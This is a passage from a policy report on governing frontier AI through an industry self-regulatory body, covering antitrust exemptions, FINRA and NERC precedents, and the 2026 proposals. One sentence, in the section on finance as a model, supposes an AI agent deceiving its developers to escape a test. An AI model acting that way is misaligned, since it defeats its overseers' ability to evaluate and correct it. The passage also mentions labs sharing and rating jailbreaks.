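The body could lower most of these risks through its own procedures. It could publish its membership criteria, have lawyers attend meetings and ban discussion of prices or launch plans. Independent staff could collect sensitive data under confidentiality agreements and show members only combined figures. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that, with suitable procedures, joint work between AI labs could benefit consumers and build trust in the industry.

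Labs that want more certainty can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say which. A favourable reply describes only the department's present intentions, and customers and states can still sue. The process often takes months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, though, officials promised to answer urgent requests within seven days.

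Another option is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research and the work of standards organisations by the rule of reason. Organisations that notify the government face only actual damages, which in the earlier example would reduce the damages from $180 million to $60 million. But the protection for a standards organisation doesn't cover the companies taking part in it, so SAFA might qualify while Google and OpenAI remained unprotected. The protection for joint research also excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, which Felstead thinks may rule out a joint pause.

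The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Thomas suggests using it to set up an early version of an AI self-regulator until Congress passes a law. Officials would have to supervise the arrangement, but the reported plan is for SAFA to operate without government oversight.

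In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials could not make an illegal agreement lawful by tacitly approving it. The case concerned oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol. The administration reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to settle their plans among themselves, but informal encouragement from the White House would not protect them if their customers sued.

### The proposed exemption

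Only Congress can give labs broad and lasting protection from antitrust law. Thomas notes that brokerage firms have it because Congress wrote their system of self-regulation into law. The main proposal for AI is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks. Google endorsed it in a press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). The bill went to the Judiciary Committee in July, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026).

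The bill would let companies share information about six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. To reduce those risks, they could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of models. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before a delay, but would not need its approval.

A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase overall risk, for example by letting a less careful company take the lead. A stricter amendment, submitted to the House Rules Committee, would remove companies' exemption if the attorney general or the FTC decided that they were acting in bad faith.

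The Senate bill has two drawbacks for a body based on open reporting. Its protection for information sharing does not cover boycotts, so members that expelled a lab would still depend on ordinary case law. It would also require the government to keep notices of joint delays secret, so customers might not know that their suppliers had agreed to hold back a product unless the labs announced the delay themselves. Congress could fix the secrecy problem by requiring a public summary of each notice.

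### What officials said in 2026

The agencies have no general guidance on how competitors may work together. They withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024 and were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead reported that several groups had asked the agencies to cover AI safety in the new guidelines.

Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Fortune reported. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that others in the administration shared it. Another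 senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### European law

An American exemption would not protect labs in Europe. EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows those that contribute to technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is no greater than necessary and enough competition remains. In principle companies can use this defence even for agreements that an American court would condemn outright, though agreements to limit output seldom qualify.

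In 2021 the European Commission decided a case much like the smog case. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

### Whether antitrust fear blocks safety work

Supporters of an exemption say that fear of lawsuits already prevents useful work. Just Security cites testimony by Chris Meserole, the head of the FMF, about Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation. He said FMF members had been cautious even in discussing how to detect this and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The article also says that a researcher who finds an urgent flaw may have to go through a slow legal review before calling a counterpart at another lab. Its authors have a stake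 in the argument because they helped develop the proposal behind the Senate bill, but Meserole's example is specific.

Critics think the labs exaggerate how much competition law restricts them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) says existing law gives labs more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work on shared safety assurances. Without an exemption, the FMF's members have exchanged jailbreaks and developed a common way to rate them.

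Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance or a business review letter. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The experts were anonymous and the Chamber represents business, so the survey is only a rough guide to professional opinion.

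Both sides are partly right, because they are often discussing different agreements. Lawyers' caution may well slow the exchange of warnings, but guidance could largely fix that. A joint delay carries a real legal risk that guidance can't remove, and it is also the agreement that a cartel would most want to present as a safety measure. Felstead observed in 2025 that labs had not yet asked for a business review letter, perhaps because they feared an unhelpful answer. They could start with a request about sharing jailbreaks, which would show with fairly little effort whether the law or their own caution was the obstacle.

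## Government backing for a private rule-maker

A voluntary body can't make a lab join, and a member that dislikes a penalty can resign. Congress could remove both weaknesses by allowing only members of the body to sell frontier models. A government agency would then oversee the body, approve its rules, hear appeals against its penalties and act itself if the body did not. Most of the 2026 plans for this copy FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees.

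Legal backing would make the body's penalties much stronger, because an expelled lab would lose nearly all its American revenue. Labs that prefer to stay outside would also lose their advantage in the American market, because they would have to follow the same rules.

The agency's power to act matters most when the members prefer weak rules. Thomas expects that without pressure, an SRO would write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. Under his design, the agency could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate.

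### One FINRA rule from draft to appeal

FINRA's Rule 4111 applies to brokerage firms with long records of misconduct. FINRA can label such a firm "restricted" and make it set aside money that it can't withdraw without FINRA's permission. The money is meant to ensure that customers who win claims against the firm can collect.

FINRA published a draft of the rule in May 2019 and invited comments. In November 2020 it filed a revised text with the SEC, which published it on 4 December. The law gives the SEC 45 days from publication to approve or reject a rule, but the agency can hold proceedings and extend the deadline to as many as 240 days. FINRA amended this rule twice during the review, and the SEC approved it on day 238. The rule took effect in January 2022, two years and eight months after the first draft.

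Each year FINRA compares every firm's record with numerical thresholds that depend on the firm's size. The record includes regulatory actions, customers' claims and the number of staff who came from expelled firms. A firm above the thresholds can argue its case and has one chance to get below them by dismissing staff. If FINRA still decides to restrict it, the firm can ask for a fast hearing.

FINRA also inspects its members at least once every four years. It can demand documents and testimony, and can bar brokers from the industry for refusing. A body of AI labs that never saw proprietary information would have no comparable power.

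Suppose an inspector finds that a restricted firm has secretly withdrawn the money. FINRA's enforcement staff could settle with the firm or file a complaint. If they filed a complaint, a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry would hear the case, and could fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm could appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, on which outsiders outnumber industry members eight to seven, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

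### FINRA's record

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). FINRA's statistics show that from 2016 to 2020, the annual number of firms it expelled fell from 24 to two, the number of people it barred fell from 517 to 246, and the fines it imposed fell from about $174 million to $57 million. These figures alone are not enough to tell whether brokers had become more honest or FINRA more lenient.

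Research on individual brokers gives some reason to suspect leniency. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, covers American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Yet many who lost their jobs over misconduct soon found work at another firm, even though FINRA makes these records public.

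FINRA did not label any firm restricted in the first year of Rule 4111, according to an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting that Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?*. SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. It advises law firms that work on securities cases, so it may be inclined to see more misconduct than FINRA does. But Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has also called its fines too low, saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

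Government supervision doesn't prevent every failure either. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that FINRA had missed several chances to investigate the brokerage firm involved in Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. The SEC also failed to stop the fraud early, although its examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997, according to its inspector general.

The SEC has sometimes corrected a failing self-regulator, though. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted certain prices for leading shares, which kept the dealers' profit margins wide. In 1996 the SEC concluded that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to police the dealers and had given them too much influence. It censured the association, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.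 The economists had worked from public price data, so even this case depended on evidence that outsiders could see.

FINRA costs well over $1 billion a year to run. Its member firms pay this, and presumably pass much of the cost on to investors. The public has few ways to hold FINRA to account for how it uses the money and its powers. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover it, and courts have generally ruled that nobody can sue it for damages over its regulatory decisions.

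### How grid standards became mandatory

American electricity companies relied on voluntary standards for nearly forty years. They founded the organisation now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a blackout in 1965 left about 30 million people without power. NERC wrote standards for keeping the grid stable, but could enforce them only through peer pressure. Peer pressure worked less well in the 1990s, when companies began to compete and became more reluctant to spend money on reliability that also benefited their rivals. After two large blackouts in 1996, companies in the west signed contracts agreeing to pay penalties for some violations. NERC asked Congress to make its standards mandatory, but the proposal was held up by disputes over wider energy bills.

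On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that FirstEnergy, the lines' owner, had not trimmed. The company's alarm software had failed, so its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The outage spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint investigation by the two governments found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards, but NERC had no power to fine it. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

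Congress did this in August 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, gave NERC the job of writing the standards. NERC submitted 107, and in March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them but told NERC to improve 56 of those. The standards became enforceable that June, nearly four years after the blackout, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

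A later case shows that a government deadline can speed up a private body. In April 2013 gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 large transformers. NERC had no standard requiring companies to protect substations from physical attack. In March 2014 FERC ordered NERC to propose one within 90 days, and NERC did so in eleven weeks. But FERC can't write a standard itself, which Thomas considers a weakness because FERC can't impose consequences if NERC's proposal is inadequate.

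Mandatory standards also do little about a danger they don't cover. After power plants in Texas froze in February 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter, and NERC published a voluntary guideline. Plants froze again in February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. A mandatory standard for cold weather didn't take effect until April 2023.

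NERC's voluntary years were useful to Congress, because NERC already had standards and experienced staff when it gained legal powers. A voluntary AI body could likewise build up standards and experienced staff before a law is passed. But Congress gave NERC those powers only after a disaster, even though NERC had been asking for them.

### The proposals of 2026

Labs had a practical reason to want a supervised body in 2026, because the government had begun to restrict models itself. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Claims Journal reported. OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. If a supervised body published its rules, labs would at least know the requirements in advance.

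That same month, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal rules. Google copied FINRA's structure and called its version a FARO. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that OpenAI's plan appeared in the same week as the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft House bill.

Hassabis's essay followed in July. Its 30-day tests before release would be voluntary at first and become compulsory once they had proved effective. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the essay. In Kahn's newsletter, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

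*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a more critical paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

| Proposal | Supervisor | Is testing compulsory? | Power to block a release | Foreign and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The federal government | At first no, later yes | Only once testing is compulsory | Foreign models sold in the US would eventually need testing; open-source experts would sit on the board |
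| Google's FARO | A federal agency, as with FINRA | At first no, later yes | Only once testing is compulsory | Covers foreign models; in the long run, each country would test its own |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans | Government; OpenAI would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Both want independent testing | No requirement that safety practices be adequate, according to ARI | Anthropic would cover developers above set levels of computation and money; OpenAI wants US-led global standards |
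| Treasury-backed plan | The SEC | Testing before release, in the version officials described in August | Not made public | Not made public |
| Thomas's design | A new agency built from part of CAISI | Yes, even for models used only inside a lab | Yes; the supervisor could also suspend a model after release | Foreign closed models need certification; open-weight models need a place on a register |

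The Treasury-backed plan would use the SEC because it has long supervised self-regulators. Thomas objects that the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. CAISI has more of the expertise but has been unstable. Kahn reported that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

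Both FINRA-style plans from Google and its AI lab start with voluntary tests, and neither sets a date when the tests automatically become compulsory. Making them compulsory would require a decision that they had "proved effective", which labs that disliked the tests could dispute for years. Thomas avoids this by asking Congress for compulsory membership from the start, but Congress may never pass such a law.

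### Why the White House plan stalled

President Trump had already retreated from firmer rules in the spring. In May, on the day he was due to sign an executive order, his former AI adviser David Sacks persuaded him by phone to cancel the signing, according to 张's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, a Chinese summary of American press reports. The narrower order he signed in June did not require companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

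Officials then worked on the FINRA-style plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. They described it to Trump and the main AI companies in mid-August. Trump phoned Mark Zuckerberg that month, and Zuckerberg raised objections. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), he argued that the body's appointees should share the president's preference for light regulation, but didn't ask Trump to drop the plan.

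Sacks proposed a rival approach, modelled on the film industry's voluntary age ratings. He had seen merit in Hassabis's idea in July, but he strongly opposed a government regulator, which he compared to a vehicle licensing office where AI models would queue for approval. In early September the White House was still considering both approaches. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would run the body under either one.

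The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft order for an AI self-regulator circulated inside the administration and then stalled. Besides the public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang, the dispute with Sacks probably contributed, since the plan's opponents inside Trump's circle had an alternative ready.

The White House had shown no public sign of reviving the order by early December. Its later steps, the Joint Commitment and the deadlines that followed, rest on voluntary promises. An order alone could not have created a full equivalent of FINRA, because only Congress can make membership compulsory and give the body's rules the force of law.

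### Constitutional limits on private power

Congress can't simply hand government power to a private group. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a new coal law because a government commission set prices and the industry's boards only assisted it. Courts still apply this distinction, so a private body may draft rules and investigate violations, but public officials must keep the final authority.

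The most direct test of the limit came in horse racing. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes and enforces safety and anti-doping rules under the FTC. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the FTC had too little control, because the agency could reject the Authority's rules only if they conflicted with the law. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules itself.

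Courts then disagreed about the Authority's enforcement powers. Two appeals courts upheld the amended law, but a third, which had ruled against the first version, found in 2024 that it still let the Authority investigate and punish people without enough supervision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three decisions and told the courts to reconsider. It had just upheld a telephone subsidy programme run with the help of a private company, because the company only advised a government agency. The Supreme Court's order did not settle whether the Authority's enforcement powers are lawful.

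FINRA lost part of one case, over its attempt to expel a member, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure in which the expulsion would take effect before the SEC reviewed it. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington ruled that this was probably unconstitutional, because the firm could go out of business before any government official had considered its case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner.

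Some lawyers think FINRA should not exist. Zac Morgan argued for the Washington Legal Foundation in August 2026 that FINRA's officials enforce federal law and must therefore be appointed as the Constitution requires for government officers. The foundation made the same argument in a brief in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If the Supreme Court accepted it, Congress could create a FINRA for AI only if the new body chose its leaders differently than FINRA does, and the independent board that Thomas wants would be much harder to defend.

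These limits hardly affect a voluntary body, which binds only companies that agree to join, but they matter more as the body's powers grow. An AI body with legal backing could safely write tests and inspect labs, but it would be wise to have the agency overseeing it review any order blocking a model before the order took effect. This review would protect the lab from an arbitrary decision, but it would also slow the body down, weakening one of the main reasons for choosing a private body.

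### Finance as a model for AI

An article published by the Cato Institute argues that this tension has gradually turned financial self-regulation into government regulation. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges to govern themselves, and the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, later said the government would keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". After experience exposed gaps in this arrangement, Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and penalties in 1975. The article predicts that a powerful AI body would also gradually become a form of government regulation.

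Cato would therefore divide the work among several smaller private bodies, each overseen by an agency that knows the subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies would test models and update their methods, while government would decide whether to block a release or punish a lab. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing, so that labs could not benefit from choosing the most lenient body.

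Specialists would probably write better tests this way. But one model can pose several dangers at once, and an AI agent that deceives its developers to escape a test doesn't clearly fall under any existing agency. A lab might pass each body's tests even though nobody had examined how the risks combine.

Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable but point to two problems that FINRA never had. First, a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be sensitive for national security. Second, there is no settled science of testing frontier models, whereas FINRA can check whether money is missing from an account. A model's certificate can also be out of date as soon as the model changes.

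A body with limited powers would largely avoid the first problem by never collecting the secrets. It would face all of the second problem, and so would a government regulator.

FINRA expelled 24 members in 2016 without disrupting the market for brokers. Expelling one of the six or so frontier labs, however, would remove a large part of the supply of frontier AI and affect millions of users, so officials would be under great pressure to avoid it. FINRA can also set thresholds by comparing thousands of firms, whereas an AI body would have too few members to establish what a normal record is.

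### Whether government should write the standards

ARI wants government to set the standards from the start. It argues that people who might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes an alternative in some detail.

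Each large developer would still publish its own safety framework, but a federal regulator, advised by the labs if they chose, would set the minimum that every framework had to meet. The regulator would update this minimum on a fixed cycle. It could relax a technical requirement if better methods made it unnecessary, but it could never reduce the level of safety that the minimum provided.

Government examiners would check whether a lab follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private assessors could help with the first check once enough qualified ones existed, but ARI would never delegate the second. The second check deals with the weakness of the Joint Commitment's audits, in which an auditor may confirm only that a company follows its own lax rules.

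In an emergency, senior officials could order a lab to stop developing or using a model, or to withdraw it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that had begun or was imminent. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Defenders of a private body reply that government would struggle to do this work well. Thomas allows $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, and the ordinary federal pay scale stops at roughly a fifth of that. Thomas concedes that Congress could let an agency pay market salaries, raise its own money from industry and skip the usual rulemaking procedures. But Congress has never given a government regulator all these freedoms, though it has repeatedly given them to SROs.

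Thomas also thinks a private body would be more independent than a government agency. The president can now remove the heads of supposedly independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss members of a non-profit's board. The turnover at CAISI lends this argument some support. But it also counts against Thomas's design, which would build the private body's supervisor from CAISI. With its directors leaving so often, the supervisor would have trouble judging whether the private body's rules were too weak.

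The argument that a private body would make rules faster is less convincing. Rule 4111 took FINRA 32 months, and several generations of AI models would be released and replaced in the time a similar process took. NERC wrote its rule on substations quickly only because a government agency gave it a deadline. A private body could probably update a test faster than a government agency could, but a rule with legal force still has to wait for the agency's approval.

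The defenders' best argument is about expertise. Labs know which failures occur in practice and which safeguards are affordable, and they may volunteer more of this knowledge to a body they helped to build. ARI accepts that regulators need this knowledge but objects to letting the labs turn it into rules. The choice between the two designs depends mainly on whether a government agency seems more likely to write poor standards because it lacks expertise or to approve weak ones because it can't tell that they are weak. Hiring enough skilled officials would reduce both risks, so the government would need to pay for them under either design.

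### Delaying law and displacing state law

A private body can delay legislation simply by existing. Sacks cited this as an advantage of the film-ratings model, saying that the industry's promotion of standards had prevented more intrusive government action. The delay is welcome if the standards work, but lawmakers may lose years in which they could have acted before they learn that the standards have failed, especially if the body publishes only what its members choose to report.

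An expiry date could limit the delay. In the Washington Examiner article, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy supports a private body but would end any mandatory scheme after five years unless Congress voted to continue it. A voluntary body could do something similar by publishing targets in advance and agreeing to support a law if it missed them. Members could still break that promise, but critics would have a specific commitment to hold them to.

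A private body can't override state law on its own. SB 53 and the laws of other states would apply to a lab whether or not it belonged to SAFA. Congress could override those laws, and labs might ask it to do so in return for accepting a federally supervised body. They have a reasonable argument, since a company that sells across the country must follow every state's rules as they change. Hoefer gives the example of Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026.

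The danger is that Congress would remove working state laws before the new body had proved itself. ARI would let federal law displace state law only if the federal system met ARI's minimum conditions, and then only for the specific tasks that Congress had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. It also opposes granting immunity from lawsuits to labs that comply with federal rules. Under its more detailed blueprint, a lab that met the federal standards would also satisfy any state requirement that was no stricter, but states could still impose stricter ones.

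The electricity law is a precedent for such a compromise. It lets states take their own measures to keep the grid reliable as long as these don't conflict with NERC's standards. New York, which had its own reliability council, may set stricter rules within the state if they don't make the grid less reliable elsewhere.
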